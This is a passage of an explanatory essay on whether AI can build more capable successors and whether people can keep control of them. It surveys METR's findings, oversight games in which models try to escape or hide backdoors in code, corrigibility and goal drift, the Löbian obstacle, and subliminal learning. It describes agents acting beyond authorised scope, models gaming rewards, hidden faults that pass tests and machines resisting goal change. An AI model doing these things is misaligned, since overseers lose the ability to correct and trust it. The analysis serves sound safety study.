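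METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. On these figures, Anthropic was still just short of a doubling due to AI, as it had reported in September, but the uncertainty is large enough that it may already have passed that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, according to Mowshowitz's post.

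Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's best unreleased model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Both figures could be right. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half the original time (0.45 + 0.55 / 12). But the employees may be wrong. Anthropic thought even the fourfold gain its staff reported in March was somewhat too high.

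Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts prevent outsiders from checking the result. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to make its progress look fast. However, METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it estimated a faster pace than Anthropic's own published figure.

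A company could double its speed once and then stay at the new speed, so a faster pace alone is not an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research is probably still below the threshold for one. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and has little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI development less than a year away. The estimate of a doubling gives little support for such a date because it comes from a period when people were directing the research.

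Better tests may not settle the matter soon. Another METR team, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), studied publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One of METR's main tests estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours two years later. Mythos Preview managed at least sixteen hours, about the most METR could measure with its existing tasks.

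### An AI that trains an AI

People outside the companies can try a small version of the whole process. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. He gave it only a general instruction, and it trained a small model without further help. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried and evaluated a variety of changes, apparently with some success.

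The new model was far weaker than the one that built it. This did not surprise Conitzer, since an ordinary user gets little computing power and the size of a model matters a great deal, but he was surprised by how easy the model was to build. He infers that current AI can carry out many of the necessary steps automatically, but not that it can come up with radically new ideas that people could not have had. He has, however, seen AI produce new research ideas in other settings. He adds that companies have better models and far more chips, so a few improvements in method might be enough for an AI to train a model more capable than itself.

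That last step is speculative. Instructions for training a small language model are widely available, so the trial mainly tested whether AI can follow known instructions. Training a leading model takes vastly more chips and time, and a mistake that loses a few minutes in a small experiment could waste a lot of money at that scale. Still, the trial is evidence against the idea that AI can only help with isolated parts of the job, because the AI connected all the parts on a small scale, with a person supplying only the goal.

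No AI is publicly known to have built a system more capable than itself without people. In June, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about an AI that could develop its own successor. A company could be hiding such a system, but METR had access to data on Anthropic's unreleased models until the end of October and found that AI was still mainly assisting researchers. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Other companies have had no comparable outside inspection.

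Claim 2 is therefore true today only of a chain in which people and machines build each successor together. Whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI that then does the work better still, depends on how much human work the definition allows. Conitzer notes that the overall process already seems much faster with AI, even though some steps still need people. He also imagines AI doing everything except supplying the hardware and approving each step. People might then approve steps they no longer understood because the AI argued that those steps were safe. They would still have formal authority, but the AI would in effect decide.

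## Can the less intelligent control the more intelligent?

Claim 3 is about the later successors in a chain, but the problem of control arises as soon as one system is more capable than its overseer. If people cannot control one such system, they have little hope of controlling a series in which each hands over to the next.

### Wiener against Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people want their machines to be both intelligent and subservient, as slaveholders want their slaves to be. He considered these wishes incompatible: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

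Wiener's other argument requires only that the machine be faster than people, not more intelligent. Even if people can eventually understand everything a machine does, they may do so only after it has finished. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. A working off switch is similarly useless to an operator who does not know when to press it. In another example, a factory set to produce as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

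Wiener's evidence included Samuel's checkers program. He said that such programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, so their makers no longer had completely effective control over them. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts published in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules.

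The checkers program was a poor example of lost control. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that by then it consistently beat Samuel, but Samuel could still switch it off or change its goal. He attributed its success to memory, accuracy and speed, and thought people would always stay on top because they had to understand a skill before they could instruct a machine in it.

Samuel was right that a machine's aims result from what people did when they built it, and that a machine with one aim may adopt others as a means to it. But developers of a trained system do not specify all its aims in advance. In the coin experiment, for example, nobody told the agent to go to the old spot and ignore the coin.

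Samuel allowed for one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. According to Burck, he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's leading models are neural networks, like some of the machines he had in mind, though they are not copies of the brain. He also expected people's control over such a machine to grow with their understanding of it, but developers can now train systems they do not understand. Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He was probably right about the computers of the time, most of which followed written instructions.

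Wiener's point about speed has held up better. In 2026, agents from several developers acted outside their authorised scope, and in some cases the developers found out only afterwards.

His argument about slavery is weaker. A Greek slave had a reason to resist his master because he had interests of his own, and his intelligence only gave him the means. An AI system gets its aims from training, so it could in principle be extremely capable and still aim only to do what its users intend. Training can go wrong, but any resulting conflict would come from the system's aims rather than its intelligence.

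A milder version of Wiener's point still holds. A navigator who obeys every order to the letter will steer the ship onto rocks the captain hasn't seen. To benefit from the navigator's better eyesight, the captain has to give him some freedom to act on it, and the navigator could use that freedom to go somewhere the captain doesn't want to go.

### The law of requisite variety

People often support the claim that control must fail with comparisons to gorillas, infants or the employers of experts, but there are also formal arguments, which are easier to test. One relies on the law of requisite variety, which Ashby stated in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. It concerns a regulator that responds to disturbances in order to keep some outcome steady. Suppose that making the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. Then

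V(O) ≥ V(D) / V(R)

where V(D) is the number of possible disturbances, V(R) is the number of responses available to the regulator, and V(O) is the smallest number of different outcomes it can achieve.

For example, imagine a dial with nine positions, numbered 0 to 8. A machine sets the dial to any position it likes. The overseer can then leave it alone or move it forward by three or six places, with 0 following 8. The overseer wants the dial to always end at 0. This is possible if the machine chose 0, 3 or 6. But from 1 the overseer can reach only 1, 4 and 7, and from 2 only 2, 5 and 8. So the overseer can at best limit the dial to three final positions, which is the nine positions divided by the overseer's three options.

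An overseer can have fewer responses than a more intelligent system has possible actions and still control it, unless control means determining every outcome. Suppose position 5 on the dial sets off an explosion and the other eight are harmless. The overseer now needs only two responses, to move the dial forward three places if it is at 5 and to leave it alone otherwise. These would still be enough if the dial had a million positions. Most overseers want something closer to this kind of control, since they don't mind how a system solves a problem as long as it avoids a few disasters.

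An off switch also breaks the condition the law depends on. If cutting the power always returns the dial to 0, that one response produces the same outcome for nine different disturbances. The law therefore does not show that a less intelligent overseer must fail. The overseer still has to recognise the dangerous position, act before the explosion and stop the machine from disabling the switch, and a more intelligent machine may make all three harder.

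### Can anyone prove that a program is safe?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their proof relies on Turing's result that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

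The argument about harm has four steps.

1. Suppose that a checker can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Build a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, carries out a harmful action.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and is harmless if T runs forever.
4. So the checker could decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

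The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no checker is right about every program, but people may still be able to prove a particular program safe. For example, a program that prints the word "hello" and then stops is easy to assess.

The result also doesn't rule out an overseer that approves only programs it can prove harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues require a successful containment strategy to block harmful programs and allow all the others. This overseer would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones. In the construction above, it could reject every program that contains the harmful action, without working out whether the program ever reaches that action.

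Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, works only for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence, they say, would be able to run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. This is a strong practical objection, since nobody knows how to prove that a current leading model is harmless. But it applies to today's methods, and the theorem does not show that future methods will have the same limits.

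The paper shows how hard even tiny programs can be to analyse. One of the simplest computers, with only five internal states plus a halting state, runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. When the paper appeared, about 40 others of the same size seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes settle every case they care about even though no general procedure exists, but doing so took decades even for machines vastly simpler than any AI model.

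The theorem also applies at any level of intelligence. Even a superintelligent overseer could not decide the question for every program, and the program it fails on may be quite stupid. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that somebody has already defined harm in precise code. In practice, writing that definition is probably a greater obstacle than undecidability.

### Predicting a better player

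The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge is usually credited with the point that people cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent being will do. A chess amateur who could predict a grandmaster's every move could play those moves and be just as good. But the amateur can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win.

This is a good reason to distrust any list of the ways a system might escape, since a more capable system may find one that nobody thought of. But an overseer does not always need to predict what the system will do. For example, the owner of the dial can keep it away from 5 without knowing where the machine will set it next.

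Whether the better player wins also depends on the game. In chess, the two sides start with equal armies, and an amateur cannot stop the game when the position looks bad. If the grandmaster starts without a queen, the result is less certain. In noughts and crosses, a child who knows how to play can draw against any superintelligence, because extra intelligence doesn't help against perfect play. Whether an overseer can win therefore depends on its initial advantages and on how much extra intelligence helps a system evade oversight.

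### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games between language models. One model, the Houdini, tries to get past oversight, and another, the Guard, tries to stop it. The researchers used the results to give each model two ratings on the scale used in chess, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. The chance that the Guard wins is

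p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where H is the Houdini's rating and G is the Guard's. If the ratings are equal, each side wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9 per cent of the time.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game, not general ability. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, but faces one whose general ability is 400 points higher. If each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at evasion, the Houdini is 200 points ahead and the Guard wins 24 per cent of the time. If each point adds only a quarter of a point, the Guard is still 100 points ahead and wins 64 per cent of the time.

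Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games, using a public ranking of chatbots as a rough measure of general ability. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher than the overseer.

| Game | What the Houdini does | Whom greater ability helps | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminates five villagers one by one while they try to vote it out | Both, but Guards more | 13.5% |
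| Debate | Argues for one of two answers before a judge, who is the Guard | Mainly the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a program that passes its tests | Both, but Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Mainly Guards | 9.4% |

These estimates are discouraging. They apply to an overseer who can use models of intermediate ability as helpers, in whatever number works best, so an overseer acting alone could not do better under the same assumptions. The figure for Debate looks high only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

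The third column is more encouraging because in three of the four games, greater ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis. If both sides became more capable and the gap stayed the same, the Guards in these games would do better. This does not help a Guard whose ability stays fixed, as human ability more or less does, unless people have trusted machines to help them.

Even Backdoor Code is less alarming than its estimate of 10 per cent suggests. In the actual games, the strongest Houdinis could not do much better than 50 per cent against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis were better at producing flaws that worked, but no better at hiding them. The estimate presumably comes from extending the trend to Houdinis stronger than any the researchers tested.

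The percentages are not forecasts of how often a real system would escape, because the researchers instructed the models to misbehave, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the escape had succeeded. Many of the hidden flaws would also have been obvious to a human programmer. The study does show that the difficulty of oversight depends heavily on the contest, so developers should choose arrangements that give the overseer an initial advantage and make extra intelligence less useful for evasion.

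The number of steps a system needs to escape also matters. Suppose a monitor has a 10 per cent chance of noticing any one suspicious action. If the system needs only one action to escape, it will probably succeed. If it needs 20 and the chances are independent, the monitor will notice at least one of them 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A weak overseer can therefore catch a stronger system whose plan has many steps. But the chances are not independent if the system works out what the monitor misses, and a more intelligent system is more likely to work this out.

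### When checking is easier than finding

An overseer does not need to be able to do a system's work to check it. In 2020, French and American researchers found the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number. The calculation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two 125-digit factors, which a computer can do almost instantly and a patient person could do by hand.

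The check works equally well if the answer comes from a superintelligence that wants to deceive us. It could refuse to answer, but it could not make two wrong numbers multiply to the right one. So a less intelligent mind can sometimes check a more intelligent one's answers.

Many things people care about lack such a check. Patients cannot find out today whether a new drug will harm them in twenty years. A government that follows a machine's economic advice never sees what would have happened otherwise. No calculation can show whether a machine has advised a family wisely about caring for an elderly parent, since reasonable people would disagree about the answer.

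Showing that something has no hidden faults is also harder than showing that it does its job. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run, or whether the model was answering their questions about it honestly. Even if the code gave the right result on a thousand examples, it might do something else on the next one.

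Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it gives alignment research to AI. It considers this comparatively safe when an objective test shows whether a fix works. When people have to judge the work, they may misjudge it and let errors pass.

Overseers can sometimes turn a hard question into easier ones. They can ask for a formal proof, break a task into steps they can check separately, or have another system look for mistakes. In a debate, for example, one system argues for an answer and another argues against it, so the judge only needs to recognise the better argument. These methods depend on the question having a suitable structure, and debate fails if the two systems cooperate to deceive the judge.

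A cautious overseer can refuse any work it cannot check, just as a cautious checker rejects programs it cannot prove harmless. This gives a less intelligent overseer a lot of control, but it may lose most of what the machine could do. A company whose rivals accept unchecked work would be under pressure to accept it too.

### Weak teachers and strong students

If people cannot check all of a system's work, they might still be able to train it to do what they want. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested this in 2023 by using small models as stand-ins for people. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then used those labels, some of which were wrong, to train a much larger model. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do without the labeling mistakes.

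They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (student with correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75, and the same student would have scored 90 if trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 90. A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would also score 60 and recover none of the gap.

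Students consistently did better than their teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with a teacher not much weaker than themselves could recover more than 40 per cent, but those with the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10 per cent. Of the three kinds of task, this is the closest to how developers train chatbots to behave well.

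On the language tasks, the researchers rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident answers, even when they conflicted with the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

That is useful if the student's answer is right and the teacher's is wrong. It would be dangerous if they disagreed about what the student should do, because the method would then teach the student to put its own aims ahead of those of the people training it. The experiments measured ability on tasks with correct answers, and none of the students was trying to resist its teacher.

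Burns and colleagues pointed out further differences between their experiments and the real problem. Their large models had learned from text written by people, so they had already seen human-level work. Future systems may have superhuman knowledge that is harder to bring out. They may also imitate human mistakes better than the large models imitated the small models' mistakes.

Later work supports the main finding but shows how much it depends on the details. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the teacher's labels as a way to draw out knowledge the student already has. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that most explanations assume the student has some advantage, such as greater capacity or training that stops before the student has learned all of the teacher's errors. Such an advantage is not always enough. In *Selective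 Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), students trained by the confidence method recovered about 61 per cent of the gap on one set of questions but did worse than their teacher on another (minus 11 per cent).

The quality of the teacher still matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how well such a student can do, and finds that they come mainly from the teacher's errors and the goal of the training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests reinforcement learning with scarce examples or unreliable rewards. It reports that some models quickly learned to earn the maximum reward by memorising, and did not improve on new problems. In the models that did improve, the reasoning steps had supported the answers even before this training.

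Anthropic has since used AI to look for better methods. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working largely by themselves, did better than a human team. According to gentic.news, they recovered 97 per cent of the gap with small models, but their method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to one of its production models. People supervising a superhuman system might not notice such a failure, because they would have no correct answers to measure the gap against.

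### Control without overpowering

Training is an attempt at alignment, which can make control less necessary. A system with the same aims as its overseer has no reason to escape, so the overseer does not need to be able to defeat it. Alfonseca and colleagues summarise a similar distinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom between capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which attempts to give it acceptable aims. Examples of capability control include isolating the system, running it on poor hardware, and shutting it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

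Limits on capability tend to make a system less useful. A machine in a sealed room with no way to communicate might be safe, but it could not tell anyone how to cure a disease. Good aims do not have this drawback, and they still protect people when the system acts too fast for them to intervene, which Wiener thought was a central problem.

The distinction exposes a gap in one common argument for Claim 3. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* says that AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions over to it, and it will often be able to take others that nobody gave it. It concludes that people will then lose control of the future, and that the future will be bad by human standards. But if the systems are aligned, a bad future does not follow from losing control. Greater skill also does not by itself explain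 why a system would take decisions that nobody gave it.

AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument, that people do not generally lose power by owning software that does its job far better than they could. That is true of a chess program or a route planner, which has no aims beyond its task. The argument is less reassuring about agents that pursue goals over long periods and can act in the world.

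Relying on a system's alignment is difficult because somebody has to check it. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is only to pass their tests may give the same answers, and there is no simple check to tell them apart, as there is for a factorisation, where one can multiply the factors. Researchers can look for evidence inside the network, or test the system when it does not seem to detect that it is being watched, but a more capable system may also be better at recognising a test.

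People have good reason to keep control of a system until they know whether it is aligned. Until then, the overseer needs to be able to stop the system and limit the damage from a mistake, but does not have to be better than the system at everything. Wiener thought that people who start a machine they can no longer interfere with should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

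## Does control last through a chain of successors?

Controlling one capable system is not enough if that system then builds another. People may have checked the first machine in a chain carefully, but the ninth machine builds the tenth. For control to last, either people must be able to correct every system in the chain, or each system must pass on people's intentions to the next.

### Small errors in a long chain

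Suppose, for illustration, that each handover has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the makers' intentions, independently of the others. The chance that the intentions survive twenty handovers is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If the chance for each handover is 95 per cent, the chance of surviving all twenty is only about 36 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all twenty, the intentions need about a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving each one.

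Handovers are probably not independent. Suppose every machine aligns its successor by the same method, and there is a 95 per cent chance that the method always works and a 5 per cent chance that it always fails. The chance that all twenty handovers succeed is then still 95 per cent. But a method that works on the second machine may fail on the tenth, which is far more capable.

The calculation also assumes that nobody ever repairs a failure. To allow for repairs, let the error be the distance between a system's aims and what the makers intended, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is a system that the makers would want to shut down at once. Each handover adds a fresh error of 0.02 and passes on the existing error multiplied by λ:

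next error = λ × current error + 0.02

The table shows the error in a chain that starts with a perfect match. These numbers are also only an illustration.

| Handovers | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8.85 |

If λ is 0.8, each successor removes a fifth of the error it inherits. The total settles at 0.10, because at that level a successor removes as much as the handover adds. If λ is 1.1, the error passes 1 at the nineteenth handover. Taking enough care at each handover to halve the fresh error to 0.01 only delays the failure to the twenty-sixth.

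Nobody has measured λ for real AI systems, and it would probably change along the chain. But much of the dispute about goal drift, a change in the systems' goals from one successor to the next, is over whether successors shrink or enlarge the errors they inherit.

### Do successors correct their makers' mistakes?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks control could last through a chain of successors if the systems are corrigible, meaning that they help people to correct them or at least do not resist. Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a slightly wrong idea of what people want would pass the mistake on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Christiano's argument that such an agent may know these preferences only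 approximately, but does know that the overseer would like the approximation to get better.

An assistant might wrongly believe that her employer hates telephone calls. If she cared about preventing calls for its own sake, she would train her replacement to prevent them too. But if she cares about doing what her employer wants, she will tell the replacement to check with him, and he will correct the mistake.

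Christiano concludes that makers only have to build a system that is close enough to corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. He compares a chain of such systems to somebody walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side leads back to the middle. He also expects more intelligent systems to be better at predicting what an overseer would object to. It takes little insight to realise that people dislike being misled, so if early systems can work this out, their successors should be able to as well. But a system can predict an objection without caring about it, so this ability helps only if each successor is also willing to accept correction.

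*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that this process would fix the faults people can see but miss the most important ones. It compares AI developers to engineers who can test a new type of cargo ship only on a lake, although the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon find and fix the leaks. After that, they can learn nothing more from the lake, and the ship may still break up in its first big storm.

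An AI may be tested in a laboratory, where it has little power and has not thought much about its own aims. Controlling it is harder after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and worked out why it does what it does. People can change in a similar way. A habit may keep a child's behaviour acceptable to her parents and teachers for years, then stop working once she examines it and decides she disagrees with it.

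Training can also make hidden faults harder to find. When developers notice bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train the model against examples of it until it stops. This may remove the cause, or it may only teach the model to pass the test, so that the fault remains but the evidence of it is gone. Asking the AI to report its own faults helps only partly, because it often can't predict its behaviour in new situations any better than the researchers can.

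Both sides could be right about different errors. Suppose nine tenths of the fresh error is visible, and each successor halves the visible error it inherits. The remaining tenth is hidden and grows by 10 per cent at each handover. The visible error would soon settle at about 0.036, so anyone testing the systems would conclude the chain was stable. But the hidden error would pass 1 at the forty-second handover.

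One proposed remedy is to go through the dangerous changes slowly, testing and correcting the system throughout. The essay argues that a system as capable as a human researcher could recognise the tests and pass them. Better tools for looking inside models would improve the odds, according to the essay, but this way of developing AI is still "near guaranteed to fail".

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. It rests on imagining flaws that would pass every test and guessing how likely they are, which the essay concedes could exaggerate the risk. The ship comparison can also support the opposite view, since engineers build ships that survive storms by calculating the stress that waves can cause and testing each component separately against it. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a trained system will behave in new conditions, and the argument against Christiano would be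 much weaker if they found one.

### Trusting a machine one cannot predict

Like its human makers, a machine that builds a more intelligent successor cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make. *Vingean reflection* points out that they could still be confident it was trying to win, because they understood how it searched for moves. The title refers to Vinge's point that we cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent being will do.

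An especially cautious machine might want proof that its successor is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied machines that approve the construction of very similar machines with the same goals, like tiles repeating across a floor. They found that the most straightforward design runs into what they called the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. MIRI's *New report: “Vingean Reflection”* (2015) presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who treat a system's reasoning about its own future versions as part of making an intelligence explosion safe.

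Löb's theorem concerns any proof system T that is powerful enough to reason about its own proofs. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement inside T that T proves φ. The theorem is:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

If a system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

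1. By a technique of Kurt Gödel's, there is a sentence ψ that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". It can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well, and therefore φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
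5. T therefore proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

A system that trusted itself about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

Suppose a machine takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. Since it can't foresee the successor's actions, it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, the machine can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. The successor's greater ability would then be wasted, because its maker would have to prove each of its actions safe in advance.

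The maker can give the guarantee if the successor uses a weaker proof system. Suppose T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on up to T₂₀. A machine that uses T₂₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁₉, which can approve one that uses T₁₈. After twenty handovers, the latest machine uses T₀ and can't approve any successor in this way. Each machine could be much faster than its maker, but it would be unable to prove some things that its maker could.

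Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but acknowledged that these only partly solved the underlying puzzles. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor look for proofs but not act, while the first machine decides what to do with them. This is logically safer, but the first machine might become a bottleneck because it would remain in charge of every action.

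The trouble extends beyond machines that build machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in game theory and computer science, become contradictory when an agent can reason about itself in this way, and it offers two logics that avoid the contradiction. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers replacing proofs with careful estimates that a machine revises as it learns more. According to the paper, such a machine could plausibly trust itself, but nobody yet has a clear picture of how the estimates would work.

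The obstacle also does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself if it chooses a complete plan at the start and only its outward behaviour affects the results. But an agent with a complete plan leaves its later self nothing to work out, so this hardly counts as trust.

An agent that decides one step at a time can get stuck with a worse outcome. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too and get $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues get a positive result for such agents by assuming that they never fall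 into traps of this kind, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption. They say such theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice.

Neither current AI models nor the engineers who build them need proofs before they act, so the Löbian obstacle would not stop a chain of such systems. It also does not prove that control must fail, but it does make it harder to reduce the risk of each handover to zero. A machine that accepts probabilities can approve a successor it is 99 per cent sure about, but the chance that twenty such independent approvals are all correct is about 82 per cent.

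### Would a machine want a successor?

A machine that cared about its own goals might refuse to build its replacement. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently capable systems would try to protect their goals from change. A machine that wants to cure malaria can predict that it will cure fewer people if someone makes it want to win at chess instead. That result is bad by its present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

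This would help preserve control if the first machine had exactly the right goals, because it would try hard to pass them on. But a machine with slightly wrong goals would try equally hard to pass those on. In the earlier formula, a machine that succeeded perfectly would have a λ of 1 and no fresh error, so the initial mistake would last forever. The machine would also resist people who wanted to correct the mistake, which is why Christiano's argument requires systems that care about correction, not just their present goals.

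The legal scholar Peter Salib uses a similar idea to argue that the chain may never start. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, he says that a machine thinking of building a more capable successor faces the same problem that people do. It can't be sure the successor will share its goals, and a successor with different goals may be powerful enough to defeat it. I. J. Good made a similar point about selfish machines in 1962.

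Salib's argument is a good reply to the assumption that every intelligent machine would want to improve itself. But it does not rule out a chain of successors, since a machine might accept the risk. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of achieving its goal alone, while a successor with the same goal would have a 90 per cent chance. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the successor will share the goal, building it raises the chance of success to at least 45 per cent. A machine that already had an 80 per cent chance would do better not to build one.

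A machine might also be in a better position than its makers were. It could experiment on copies of itself, and it might improve itself in many small steps, checking after each one that its goals had not changed. Each step would then be less risky, but there would be more of them, so the risk would still compound.

Most importantly, an AI system may not be the one that decides whether to build its successor. AI systems help build their successors today because companies tell them to, and they can do this without having the result as a goal. A system with no long-term goals would have none to protect by refusing. A refusal would slow the chain down, but it would also mean that the makers had already lost some control over the system.

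### What experiments have found

Experiments have shown that one model can pass a trait to another through data in which the trait is not visible. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait from the data, then trained a student model on it. The student became fond of owls too. A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in the same way. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), Gong, Bi and colleagues cite the work as a demonstration of this hidden transmission.

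This matters for a chain because developers often train models on data that earlier models produced. A person reading the numbers would see nothing wrong. However, Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Companies could therefore reduce this risk by training each successor from scratch or on data from an unrelated model. The experiment also tested whether a trait passes from one model to another, so it does not show that traits grow stronger over many generations.

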